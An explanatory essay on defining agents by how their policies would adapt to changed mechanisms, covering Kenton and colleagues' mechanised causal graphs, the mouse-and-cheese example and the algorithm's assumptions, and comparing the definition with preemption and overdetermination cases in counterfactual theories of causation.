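# Defining agents by how they would adapt, and whether redundancy cases refute the definition

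## What does it mean to define an agent by what it would do in a different world?

In philosophy, economics and computer science, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal or a company. The word also has a much broader sense, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which anything that changes something else is an agent, so agents are nearly everywhere. Theories of agency are meant to distinguish goal-pursuing systems from the rest. One family of theories does this by considering what a system would do if the world worked differently. The most developed version is in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022).

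The paper compares a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to make as much profit as it can, and would probably charge something else if it found out that its customers cared more about price. It charges what it does because of the effect the price has. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block the flow of water through a pipe, but its fit is luck, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

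Under the *adaptation definition*, which generalises from this contrast, an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for acting) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The definition is meant to separate systems "moved by reasons", a phrase Kenton and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, from systems whose output is optimal by accident. Kenton and colleagues also had a practical motive. Researchers who study the safety of machine-learning systems often draw causal diagrams that label some parts as agents, often without much argument for the labels, and if the labels are wrong, the safety analysis may be wrong too.

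In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a sprinkler. Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If the grass didn't need water, he likely wouldn't turn it on. To make the definition precise, we need to explain what "because" means here, using some terms from the theory of causation.

### The mouse, the ice and the cheese

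Kenton and colleagues' running example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it sometimes slides the opposite way from the one it chose. There is cheese in one of the end squares, usually the one on the right.

A *variable* is a feature of the situation that can take different values. This world has three: the mouse's choice *D* (left or right), the square *X* where the mouse ends up, and *U*, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The modeller must know how to measure and set each variable, and the variable's possible values must cover every outcome without overlapping.

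A *causal graph* joins the variables with arrows, here *D* → *X* → *U*. The arrow from *D* to *X* means that changing the mouse's choice, while holding everything else fixed, would change where the mouse is likely to end up. There is no arrow straight from *D* to *U* because, once the mouse is in the right-hand square, the direction it meant to go doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese. The *context* is the set of values at which the experimenter holds the other variables. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality a brief introduction*, draw an arrow if the influence appears in at least one context, even if it doesn't appear in all of them.

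Behind the arrows stand *structural equations*, one for each variable:

$$D = \pi(\varepsilon_D), \qquad X = f_X(D, \varepsilon_X), \qquad U = f_U(X, \varepsilon_U)$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms represent chance on a particular occasion. If $\varepsilon_X$ is "keeps its footing", *X* equals *D*; if it is "slips", *X* is the opposite square. $\varepsilon_U$ determines where the cheese is, and $f_U$ returns 1 if the mouse is there too.

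An *intervention* overrides one of these equations and leaves the others alone. Suppose an experimenter picks up the mouse and puts it down on the left. This replaces the equation for *X* with the constant "left", which causal modellers write as do(*X* = left). The mouse's choice and the cheese's location stay the same. Interventions also define the direction of causation. Hammond and colleagues point out that turning on the sprinkler today changes how green the grass is tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow does nothing to the sprinkler today. A gentler kind of intervention replaces an equation with another equation instead of a constant. For example, if someone scattered sand on the ice, the mouse's position would still depend on its choice, but more reliably.

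The remaining symbol, $\pi$, is the *policy*, or decision rule, which maps what a system observes to what it does. This mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its policy is as simple as "go right" or "go right nine times out of ten". Mr Jones can see the weather, so a sensible policy for him is to turn on the sprinkler whenever it isn't raining.

The definition concerns policies, not actions. Mr Jones can follow the same policy every day and still act differently when it rains, by leaving the sprinkler off. Suppose an automatic door opens when someone approaches and stays shut otherwise, so its behaviour varies through the day. If the door is rehung so that the motor's "open" movement shuts it, the motor will still run in the same direction whenever someone approaches. The door reacts to its surroundings, but it doesn't adapt to a change in what its own movements do.

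### Changing one event and changing how things work

An experimenter can change the mouse's world in two different ways. She can interfere with a single run, for instance by carrying the mouse to the left-hand square, or she can change how things generally go, for instance by putting the cheese on the left most of the time from now on.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference by imagining that the mouse goes through the same set-up repeatedly and learns only from earlier rounds. The mouse can discover and respond to a change that holds in every round, but interference in a single round, after the learning has settled down, comes too late for it to respond. Similarly, according to Hammond and colleagues, Mr Jones can pick a different watering policy only if someone tells him about a change to the grass before he decides about the sprinkler.

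The theory tracks this with two layers of variables. *D*, *X* and *U* are *object-level variables*, which describe what happens in one run. Each has a *mechanism variable* that sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for the cheese is where it tends to lie, and the mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy. A *mechanism intervention* changes a mechanism variable in a way that the system under test can respond to. The definition's phrase about actions influencing the world "in a different way" refers to this kind of change.

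If the general rule changes so that the cheese is on the left, a mouse that learns of the change starts going left. The way cheese depends on position has then influenced the mouse's policy, against the direction of the arrows that lead from choice to position to cheese. MacDermott and colleagues call this loop, which a rock in a pipe lacks, "backwards causality", though nothing travels back in time, because the mouse has learned from earlier rounds what its choices lead to.

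The one-sentence definition leaves two things open. The first is how a change in the world reaches the agent's policy. Kenton and colleagues say the firm would reprice if someone made it aware of the change in its customers, and they attach the same condition to the mouse. A firm that nobody told would keep its old price, but it would be silly to conclude that it wasn't an agent. Any experiment of this kind therefore needs some channel, whether learning, language or redesign, through which the change can reach the policy.

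The definition also requires a change of policy, but not a successful one. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, observes that an agent that kept succeeding while the mechanisms around it changed would need a model of the world to keep track of what each mechanism does. A mouse that takes weeks to notice that the cheese has moved, and then goes left only slightly more often, has adapted, though it falls well short of consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues treat the speed and effectiveness of adaptation as matters of degree, which seems right, but it means that a yes or no answer to "is it an agent?" leaves out a good deal of information.

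### Where the idea comes from, and what it competes with

The closest ancestor of this definition is Dennett's *intentional stance*. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes it as a way of predicting behaviour. One treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really is a believer.

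Dennett illustrated the problem with the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. We would then predict, correctly, that it will stay put. Dennett answered that the stance adds no predictive power in this case, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The adaptation definition instead excludes the lectern because it would stay put even if the centre of the civilised world moved to another city and staying put no longer served its supposed desire.

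Dennett hints at this answer in the same essay. He argues that once a device has enough senses and ways of acting, putting it in a changed environment will cause it to shift into a new internal state in which it works effectively there. He was explaining how a system's states come to be about something in particular, and he did not offer adaptation as a definition of agency. Kenton and colleagues say their definition could be either an elaboration of the intentional stance or an alternative to it, depending on how one reads Dennett.

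They say the same of cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. One of its founding texts is a wartime essay, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, grew out of Norbert Wiener's work with Julian Bigelow on a device for predicting the flight of enemy aircraft. In it Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, meaning that signals from the goal correct the output as it goes along. This is close to adaptation but weaker. Imagine a torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship. It corrects its course continually, so it has feedback of the right kind. If someone crossed the wires to its rudder, the same steering rule would carry it away from the ship, and nothing in the torpedo would revise the rule. (The thermostat raises the same difficulty.)

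Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. There are two ways to describe a system. A "device" description gives a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" description gives a goal and supposes that the system pursues it more or less well. Given a record of behaviour, and with even odds at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

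$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability that a weighted mixture of goal descriptions gives to the observed outputs, and $M_d$ is the same for device descriptions. In the idealised version a device description *ℓ* bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so long-winded descriptions pay heavily. A falling stone comes out as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola and Newton's physics does. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo goes the other way. Its input-output rule is an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

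Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the compression account. When a system has only a handful of possible behaviours, as the mouse does, every policy is already so short that a goal cannot compress it further. The calculation also uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it may classify an accidentally optimal system as an agent. The rock is a poor example of this second problem, because "stay put" is about as short as a rule can be and a goal is unlikely to shorten it. The objection is stronger for long, fixed rules that happen to be good ones. If the rules of Go changed, AlphaGo's network, with its weights frozen, would keep playing the old game. The compression account classifies the network as an agent, while the adaptation definition, applied to the network alone, does not.

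*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) reintroduces adaptation to handle a case much like the lectern. It counts a variable as an agent if the variable's policy is always a best response, given some measure of what it values. But every variable passes this test, because it can be assigned a measure that values all outcomes equally, which makes any policy a best response. The paper therefore adds the notion of a *non-trivial* agent, one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it.

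### When something else keeps the behaviour the same

This definition depends on what a system would have done if the world had been different. Some philosophers similarly defined a cause as an event without which the effect would not have happened. They had difficulty with cases where a backup would have produced the same effect, because the real cause then seemed to make no difference. Defining agency by what a system would have done may have similar problems, either excluding real agents or including systems that aren't agents.

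The definition can miss a real agent. Suppose an experimenter carries the mouse to the cheese whenever it sets off the wrong way. She then moves the cheese to the left. The mouse keeps setting off to the right, since it gets fed either way, and she records no adaptation. Yet the mouse is as hungry as before, and it would soon start going left if she stopped carrying it.

The definition can also count a non-agent as an agent. Suppose the mouse is replaced with a clockwork toy, which the experimenter turns to face the cheese each time she moves it. The toy's "policy" now follows the cheese perfectly, but the experimenter is doing all the adapting, so the toy shouldn't qualify unless she counts as part of the system.

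Kenton and colleagues acknowledge both risks. Their procedure is sure to find a decision only under certain conditions, including that the experimenter can make some change that alters which policy is best. That condition fails while the kindly experimenter is standing there. They also warn that the procedure may generate false positives. To rule these out, they need stronger assumptions, including that only real decisions respond in the way the procedure looks for, which comes close to assuming that cases like the toy mouse don't occur.

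Further testing can fix only one of the two errors. The one-sentence definition requires only that some change would shift the policy, so a missed agent can be found by trying more changes, such as sending the experimenter out of the room. The toy has already passed, so trying more changes can't disqualify it. A redundancy case counts against the definition itself, and not just against a hasty experiment, if no change to how the world works would make a real agent alter its policy, or if something that is plainly not an agent passes a properly run test.

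## How does a mechanised causal graph test for agents?

Kenton and colleagues suppose that the mouse ends up in the square it chose with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, so the expected payoff of a choice is the probability that it leads to the cheese.

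A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. It can keep its footing when the cheese is on the right, or slip left when the cheese is on the left:

$$\text{right:}\quad pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

$$\text{left:}\quad p(1-q) + (1-p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

so going right is best exactly when this product is positive, which happens when *p* and *q* are both above one half or both below it. If an experimenter lowers *q* to 0.1, the two payoffs swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change should go left. If she also replaces the ice with a surface that usually sends the mouse the wrong way, it should go right again, because it now has to aim away from the cheese. This table gives the best choice, with its payoff, in nine settings.

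| | Cheese usually right (*q* = 0.9) | Cheese equally likely on either side (*q* = 0.5) | Cheese usually left (*q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse usually keeps its footing (*p* = 0.75) | right (0.70) | tie (0.50) | left (0.70) |
| Final square is a coin toss (*p* = 0.5) | tie (0.50) | tie (0.50) | tie (0.50) |
| Mouse usually slips (*p* = 0.25) | left (0.70) | tie (0.50) | right (0.70) |

Some changes to the cheese don't affect the best policy. For example, right is still the better choice when *q* drops from 0.9 to 0.6. In the middle row, the location of the cheese doesn't matter, so someone who tested the mouse only on that ice would conclude that it doesn't care about cheese.

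### The two-layer model

A *mechanised structural causal model* is a set of structural equations that pairs each object-level variable with exactly one mechanism variable. A tilde marks each mechanism variable, so $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness *p*, $\tilde U$ is the cheese probability *q*, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy.

The graph of such a model can contain three kinds of arrow. Object-level arrows join events, as in *D* → *X* → *U*. Functional arrows run from each mechanism to the variable it controls. Mechanism arrows run between mechanisms, such as $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, which appears when the mouse's policy depends on where the cheese is. Mechanism arrows can form loops, but object-level arrows cannot. For example, two rival firms can each set their prices in response to the other's pricing rule. Kenton and colleagues assume that even with such loops, the equations have exactly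 one solution under every intervention.

Causal modellers usually assume there are no mechanism arrows. For example, the law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Agents violate this assumption because their decision rules depend on how the rest of the world works.

It is less obvious what a mechanism variable corresponds to in a real experiment. Kenton and colleagues interpret it using repeated play, and in an appendix they derive a mechanism arrow from an ordinary causal graph. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses among slot machines. Its policy in round two depends on its choice and reward in round one, and that reward depended on the machines' payout rule, so a path runs from the payout rule through the first reward to the second policy. If the modeller leaves the events of round one out of the graph, this path becomes a single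 arrow from payout rule to policy. She then merges the two rounds' payout rules into one variable and the two policies into another. Setting a merged variable means setting it in both rounds, while observing it means observing its value in the later round.

On the same reading, an experimenter measures a policy by waiting until learning has settled, recording many rounds and taking the action frequencies. An exact measurement would need infinitely many rounds.

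Commenting on a summary that Kenton and colleagues posted online, Roman Leventov objected that people can change a policy in response to a single event, without waiting for the next round. An arrow should then run from the event to the policy. This seems right, but the procedure can't include such an arrow, because an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism belongs to none of the three kinds. The algorithm described below stops with an error if given one. An experimenter could try dividing time into shorter rounds, so that the event falls in an earlier round than the response, but that only helps if the shorter rounds still resemble one another.

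Another commenter doubted that there is any way to tell which parts of a physical system count as its policy. Kenton and colleagues replied that the appendix shows how to derive a natural division from only the object-level variables of a repeated game. This answer is reasonable for repeated cases such as mice and slot machines, but less helpful for a one-off decision.

### Interventions before and after the policy is chosen

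*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) developed the framework that Kenton and colleagues adapt. It calls mechanism interventions *pre-policy*, because agents know about them when they choose their policies, and object-level interventions *post-policy*, because agents don't know about them at that point.

Its main example is a job market. A worker, equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university before applying to a firm. The firm wants to hire hard workers, but its automated hiring system is given only the applicant's education. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 to a hard worker and 2 to a lazy one.

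If someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm knowing, the hiring rule stays the same. The worker's expected payoff then ranges from −1.5, if the rule rejects graduates, to 3.5, if it accepts them. If a fair lottery instead decides who goes to university and the firm knows this, the firm learns nothing about an applicant from a degree, and its best rule is to offer everyone a job. The worker's expected payoff is then 5 minus half of 1.5, or 4.25.

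The distinction concerns what the agents know, and the order of events matters only because it affects what they know. If the experimenter announces on Monday that she will move the cheese on Friday, the change is pre-policy for a mouse that understands her. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to interventions that only some of the agents can see. In an experiment on two firms, one therefore has to record both the change in demand for their products and which firm knew about it.

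### Finding the arrows

Algorithm 1 of *Discovering Agents* builds the mechanised graph from experiments. It begins with a procedure called *leave-one-out causal discovery*. To find out whether *W* influences *V*, the experimenter fixes every other variable, sets *W* first to one value and then to another, and compares the results for *V*. She draws an arrow from *W* to *V* if, for some setting *y* of the other variables *Y* and some pair of values *w* and *w′*,

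$$P(V \mid \text{do}(Y=y,\, W=w)) \neq P(V \mid \text{do}(Y=y,\, W=w'))$$

She repeats this for every ordered pair of variables, mechanisms included.

The experimenter draws an arrow to *V* if *V* responds in at least one context, even if it doesn't respond in others. For example, with the ice at *p* = 0.5, moving the cheese doesn't change the mouse's policy. With the ice at *p* = 0.75, moving the cheese from mostly right to mostly left reverses the policy, so the experimenter draws an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* has the same rule for games, where a mechanism is relevant to a decision rule if two settings that differ only in that mechanism call for different rational responses.

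This makes a dependence hard to miss even if it is hidden in some contexts, which matters for redundancy cases. However, the experimenter can't rule out a dependence until they have tried every context. The mouse's six variables give only thirty ordered pairs, but the number of contexts grows exponentially with the number of variables. With twenty variables that had two settings each, every pair would have 262,144 contexts, and a real mechanism such as slipperiness has far more than two settings. Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods that rely on further assumptions. In the online discussion, they say that running the experiment matters less than its being possible in principle, because that possibility gives disagreements about what is an agent a definite meaning.

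Holding everything else fixed also removes indirect influence, so one has to look for paths as well as single arrows. Kenton and colleagues describe a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In an earlier analysis, researchers had judged this design safe because they found that the system had no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But suppose the designers fitted the model to past clicks. If people's opinions had reacted differently to recommended content, the predictions and therefore the recommendations would have been different. Leave-one-out discovery finds no direct arrow to the recommender's policy from the way opinions react, because it holds the prediction rule fixed. It does find an arrow from the way opinions react into the prediction rule, and another from the prediction rule to the policy. Together these arrows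 show that the system adapts to the way its recommendations influence people.

### Telling goals from means

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares where it ends up only because of the cheese. The rest of Algorithm 1 separates these responses by cutting connections and checking which responses remain.

The tool for cutting is a *structural mechanism intervention*. This sets a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes:

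$$\Pr(V \mid \text{causes of } V,\, \text{do}(\tilde V = \tilde v)) = \Pr(V \mid \text{do}(\tilde V = \tilde v))$$

The mouse's world contains two examples of such a cut. At *p* = 0.5 the mouse's final square no longer depends on its choice, and at *q* = 0.5 its chance of cheese no longer depends on its square. The cut has to be a mechanism intervention so that the mouse can find out about it.

A mechanism arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ is a *terminal edge* if it meets two conditions:

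- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$, in at least one context, after the experimenter has stopped *W* from affecting its object-level children (the variables its arrows point to).
- $\tilde V$ never responds to $\tilde W$ once she has stopped *V* from affecting its own children.

*W* must matter for its own sake if a response persists even when *W* has no further effects. If a response disappears when *V* has no further effects, *V* was responding because of the effects it could have.

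The cheese arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ meets both conditions. *U* has no children, so there are no links to cut and the response remains. When the ice makes the mouse's position a coin toss, its choice has no effect, and its policy no longer responds to where the cheese is likely to be. The ice arrow $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ fails the first condition. When *q* = 0.5, the mouse's position has no bearing on whether it gets cheese, so the product (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) is zero whatever the ice is like, and the mouse has no reason to respond to slipperiness.

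Cutting a variable off from its effects can also rule out a system that the one-sentence definition would wrongly count as an agent. One example is the clockwork toy that an experimenter turns to face the cheese each time she moves it. If the toy is on ice, where its direction makes no difference, and she still turns it out of habit, its "policy" still follows the cheese, but the arrow loses its terminal label and the test classifies the toy as a non-agent. If she turns it only when that would help it reach the cheese, the arrow keeps the label. The test therefore excludes adaptation that doesn't depend on consequences, but it can't distinguish the toy's purposes from those of whoever turns it.

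### Reading off the agents

Algorithm 2 turns the labelled graph into a *game graph*, a diagram of decisions, goals and chance events. For each terminal edge $\tilde W \to \tilde V$, *V* is a decision and *W* is a utility, something an agent values for its own sake. Every other variable is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, either directly or through other decisions and utilities.

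The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, so *D* is a decision, *U* is a utility, *X* is a chance variable and there is one agent. A plain chain of causes whose mechanisms don't respond to one another has no terminal edges and so no agents. Kenton and colleagues also apply the procedure to systems whose actions a human can override, and to a learning system made of an "actor" and a "critic", where they find two agents.

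A third algorithm does the reverse, converting a game graph into the mechanised graph it implies. A researcher who has already drawn a diagram of agents can use it to predict which responses an experiment should find if the diagram is right.

### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 of *Discovering Agents* says that, under five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers the true game graph, with the right arrows, decisions, utilities and agents. In plain terms the assumptions are:

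1. *Separate agents.* Draw a line from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it can affect without passing through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected piece of the resulting diagram must contain all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each.
2. *Best response.* Whatever the mechanisms are, every agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in every situation it might face, given the other agents' policies.
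3. *Fixed tie-breaking.* Each agent ranks its possible policies in a fixed order, and when several are equally good it takes the one highest in the ranking.
4. *Only decisions adapt for a purpose.* Terminal edges point only at the mechanisms of real decisions.
5. *Free choice of mechanisms.* The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way she likes.

The mouse example illustrates the proof that the procedure finds every decision. The separate-agents assumption guarantees a path from the decision to some utility. The experimenter, who can choose mechanisms freely, makes each variable on the path copy the one before it and makes everything else ignore the decision. For the mouse, this means perfect footing and cheese that is always on the right. The mouse chooses its best response and goes right. The experimenter then inverts the last step so that the cheese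 is always on the left, and the mouse goes left, which establishes the arrow. Finally, she cuts the mouse's choice off from its effects. Every policy now has the same payoff, and fixed tie-breaking keeps the policy unchanged, so the arrow keeps its terminal label.

Best response, as stated, is a very demanding assumption. With *p* = 0.75, the mouse must switch sides as soon as *q* drops below one half. At *q* = 0.49, going left raises its chance of cheese by only one percentage point, and no real mouse would notice. The part of the proof that finds decisions needs a much weaker assumption, since it uses a case in which one choice always brings cheese and the other never does. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* notes that its framework can also represent agents who settle for a policy within some margin of the best. A mouse that ignored differences of up to five percentage points would switch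 at *q* = 0.45 instead of 0.5, and the experimenter would still identify it as an agent. She would miss a mouse that was too slow or too set in its ways to respond even to the most extreme change she can make.

Without fixed tie-breaking, a real agent can fail the test. Suppose a mouse heads towards the smell of cheese even when the ice makes its final position a coin toss, so that its choice of direction makes no difference. Its policy would still follow the cheese after the experimenter had cut its choice off from its effects. She would then remove the terminal label, and with it the evidence that the mouse was an agent. Changing direction without a reason can also mislead her about what the agent values. If the mouse changed direction whenever the ice changed, even with the cheese equally likely to be on either side, it would seem to value its position for its own sake.

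*Reasoning about Causality in Games* avoids this problem in theory by comparing the whole set of best policies in each setting, which doesn't change when the mouse switches between two equally good options. But an experimenter sees only the policy the mouse adopts, so she has to assume that it doesn't switch between equally good options, or find some other way to recognise when it does.

The free choice of mechanisms is the most powerful of the five. It lets the experimenter remove anything that prevents a decision from having its effect, which guarantees that in at least one context the agent's choice determines the outcome. This may be realistic in a software simulation, but in a laboratory it would require, among other things, ice on which the mouse always slips the wrong way.

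There can also be logical obstacles to setting variables independently. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine two agents, one who wants more bicycles in the world and one who wants fewer. If each agent's utility were a separate variable, setting one would constrain the other. They therefore treat a utility as a function of the variables in the graph rather than as a variable itself.

To prove that only decisions get labelled as decisions, Kenton and colleagues appeal directly to the assumption that only decisions adapt for a purpose, and they give no further argument. The assumption still allows other dependences between mechanisms, such as the one between people's reactions and the recommender's prediction rule, as long as they aren't terminal edges.

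Kenton and colleagues consider the separate-agents assumption the most restrictive of the five and call the others more benign. That may be right for diagrams of software, but free choice of mechanisms and best response seem at least as hard to satisfy for a physical system.

### Dropping the strong assumptions

The procedure finds decisions under much weaker conditions, though it may then also give false positives. The model must include the agent's goal or a step towards it, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. There must also be a mechanism intervention that changes which policy is best and that the policy can respond to. These conditions don't require perfect optimisation or the ability to set every mechanism at will.

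When the separate-agents assumption fails, the algorithm can miscount agents. Kenton and colleagues' example is an *assistance game*, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. The human acts, the robot watches and acts, and then each has another turn. Both want the same thing, so all four decisions connect to a single utility. In their view, Algorithm 1 still draws the correct mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 assigns all four decisions to one agent. They suggest a possible fix based on memory. A single agent that remembers enough of what it has seen and done can settle its last decision rule first and work backwards, so its decision rules never depend on one another in a circle. A circle would therefore indicate more than one agent. The error is fairly mild, since the procedure still detects that someone is making decisions.

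The assumption can also fail in a way that causes the procedure to miss an agent. Kenton and colleagues describe two agents in which the first one's decision affects only the second one's utility, while the second one's decision affects the first one's utility. For example, a parent might pay a child for tidying a room. The payment comes after the tidying and has no effect on the room, but the *policy* of paying does, because it changes what the child does. Leave-one-out discovery holds the child's policy fixed while it tests the parent's, so paying makes no difference to whether the room gets tidied. The procedure therefore classifies the payment as a chance event and omits the parent from the game graph, although the parent would stop paying if it no longer got the room tidied.

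## Which cases defeated simple counterfactual definitions of causation?

An event passes the *but-for test* as a cause of an effect if the effect would not have happened without it. Courts use this test, and David Hume gave a version of it in 1748, when he wrote that without the cause the effect "never had existed". The test works well in ordinary cases. If someone knocks a vase off a shelf and it breaks, the knock passes as a cause because the vase would not have broken without it.

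The but-for test defines *actual causation*, which concerns what brought about one particular event. An arrow in the mouse's causal graph represents a more general relation, which requires only one context in which changing one variable would change another. Halpern and Pearl point out in *Causes and Explanations* (2005) that many of the difficulties with events disappear when the question is whether one variable influences another. A case that defeats the but-for test therefore isn't necessarily a problem for a definition of agency built on causal graphs.

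### Chains of dependence

Hume's formula long attracted few followers because philosophers had no clear account of what makes a claim about what would have happened true. *Causation* (Lewis, 1973) used an account that compares possible worlds. "If *A* had happened, *C* would have happened" is true if some world where both happen is closer to ours than any world where *A* happens without *C*. A world is closer the more it resembles ours overall, in its particular facts and in its laws.

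This leaves open what to keep the same. Lewis asks whether, if a barometer had shown a higher reading, the air pressure would have been higher or the barometer would have been faulty. He prefers the second answer, because a faulty barometer is a smaller departure from reality than different weather. In general, he doesn't reason backwards from a missing effect to a missing cause.

Lewis accepted that an event which passes the but-for test is a cause, but he denied that every cause passes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains why with an example in which two assassins, A and B, take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B holds his fire when he sees A pull the trigger. A's action clearly caused the death, and B's did not. But if A had not fired, B would have shot the dictator, so A's action fails the but-for test.

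This is a case of *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect but a backup would otherwise have produced it. Philosophers call it *early* preemption when, as here, the backup process stops before the main one finishes.

To repair the definition, Lewis looked for a chain of events, each of which passes the but-for test as a cause of the next. A's bullet wouldn't be halfway to its target if A hadn't taken aim. By this time B has given up, so the dictator would survive if the bullet weren't there. These two links connect A's action to the death, and no such chain starts from B's action.

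The repair depends on the rule against reasoning backwards. Lewis imagines that A fires as before but the bullet somehow fails to arrive, after B has already decided not to shoot. Without the rule, someone could object that if the bullet hadn't been in the air, A couldn't have fired, and then B would have.

The chain rule also gives a counterintuitive result in Ned Hall's example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and walks on. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to be able to walk on, so by the chain rule the boulder caused him to walk on. Most people find this odd because ducking only cancelled out the threat from the boulder. Lewis accepted the conclusion and thought it seemed odd because people confuse what boulders generally do to hikers with what this one did.

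### A backup that is still on its way

Hall also devised the best-known problem case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's didn't, but without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

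Chains of counterfactual dependence don't help here, because no event between Suzy's throw and the shattering can serve as a link. Billy's rock is on its way throughout the flight of Suzy's, so the bottle would still break if hers vanished at any point. This is *late* preemption, because the main process stops the backup only by producing the effect.

Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, gives two reasons not to rely on the reply that Billy's rock would have caused a *different* shattering, slightly later and with the glass flying in other directions. First, we normally allow that the same event could have happened a little later, so it would be inconsistent to become strict about this only when we need to identify a cause. Second, being strict would count far too many things as causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects exactly when he dies,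 so it would count as a cause of his death.

Lewis had earlier tried a different solution, *quasi-dependence*. Suppose Suzy makes exactly the same throw on a day when Billy is at home. The shattering then depends on her throw in the ordinary way. What happens between her hand and the bottle is the same on both days, so if that process is causal when she throws alone, it should also be causal when Billy throws too. As expected, this counts Suzy's throw as a cause, but not Billy's, because his rock never hits an intact bottle.

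### Two sufficient causes at once

Now suppose the two rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, so neither throw is a backup for the other. In this case, called *symmetric overdetermination*, both throws fail the but-for test, although the bottle would have survived if neither child had thrown. The test doesn't detect that the breaking depends on the two throws together because it removes only one throw at a time. Chains of dependence fail for the same reason as before.

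The verdict a good theory should give is less clear. In 1973 Lewis dismissed such cases as useless for testing theories because he had no firm opinion about them. He later described two options: either each throw is a cause, or neither is, though the combination may still be one. Schaffer (2003) describes two rocks that break a window together as *overdetermining causes*, provided that neither arrives first or knocks the other off course. On any of these views, there is no basis for singling out one child, because nothing distinguishes the throws. It would be hard to accept a theory on which there is no cause at all, not even the combination.

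### Trumping

In early and late preemption, something interrupts the backup process. *Trumping Preemption* (Schaffer 2000) describes a case in which nothing need interrupt it. Under a law of magic, only the first spell cast each day takes effect, and it does so at midnight. Merlin casts the day's first spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, Morgana casts the same spell at six, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Only Merlin's spell caused this, because it came first. Yet either spell would have been enough without the other, so neither passes the but-for test.

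Lewis discusses a less magical version, which he credits to Bas van Fraassen. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same time, and the soldiers advance. They would have obeyed either officer alone, but when orders conflict they follow the major. Lewis concludes that they advance because of the major's order.

This case persuaded Lewis to abandon quasi-dependence. If the signal from the sergeant's shout runs its full course in the soldiers' brains, the process is the same as if he were shouting alone, and an order shouted alone would certainly be a cause. Quasi-dependence would then count the sergeant's order as a cause here too. Lewis admitted that hearing the major might block the sergeant's signal, which would make this an ordinary case of interruption. But he thought a definition of causation should also be right about the version without a block, which is at least possible.

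His final theory replaced simple dependence, which concerns only what would happen if the cause were absent, with *influence*. One event influences another if a range of fairly small changes to the first, including changes in how and when it happens, would alter whether, when or how the second happens. One event causes another if a chain of influence links them.

If the major had shouted "Take cover!", the soldiers would have taken cover, whereas changing the sergeant's order would have made practically no difference. If Suzy's rock had been heavier or thrown earlier, the bottle would have shattered differently, but the same changes to Billy's throw would have had almost no effect on the shattering. Like the adaptation definition, influence is defined by a pattern of responses to a range of changes.

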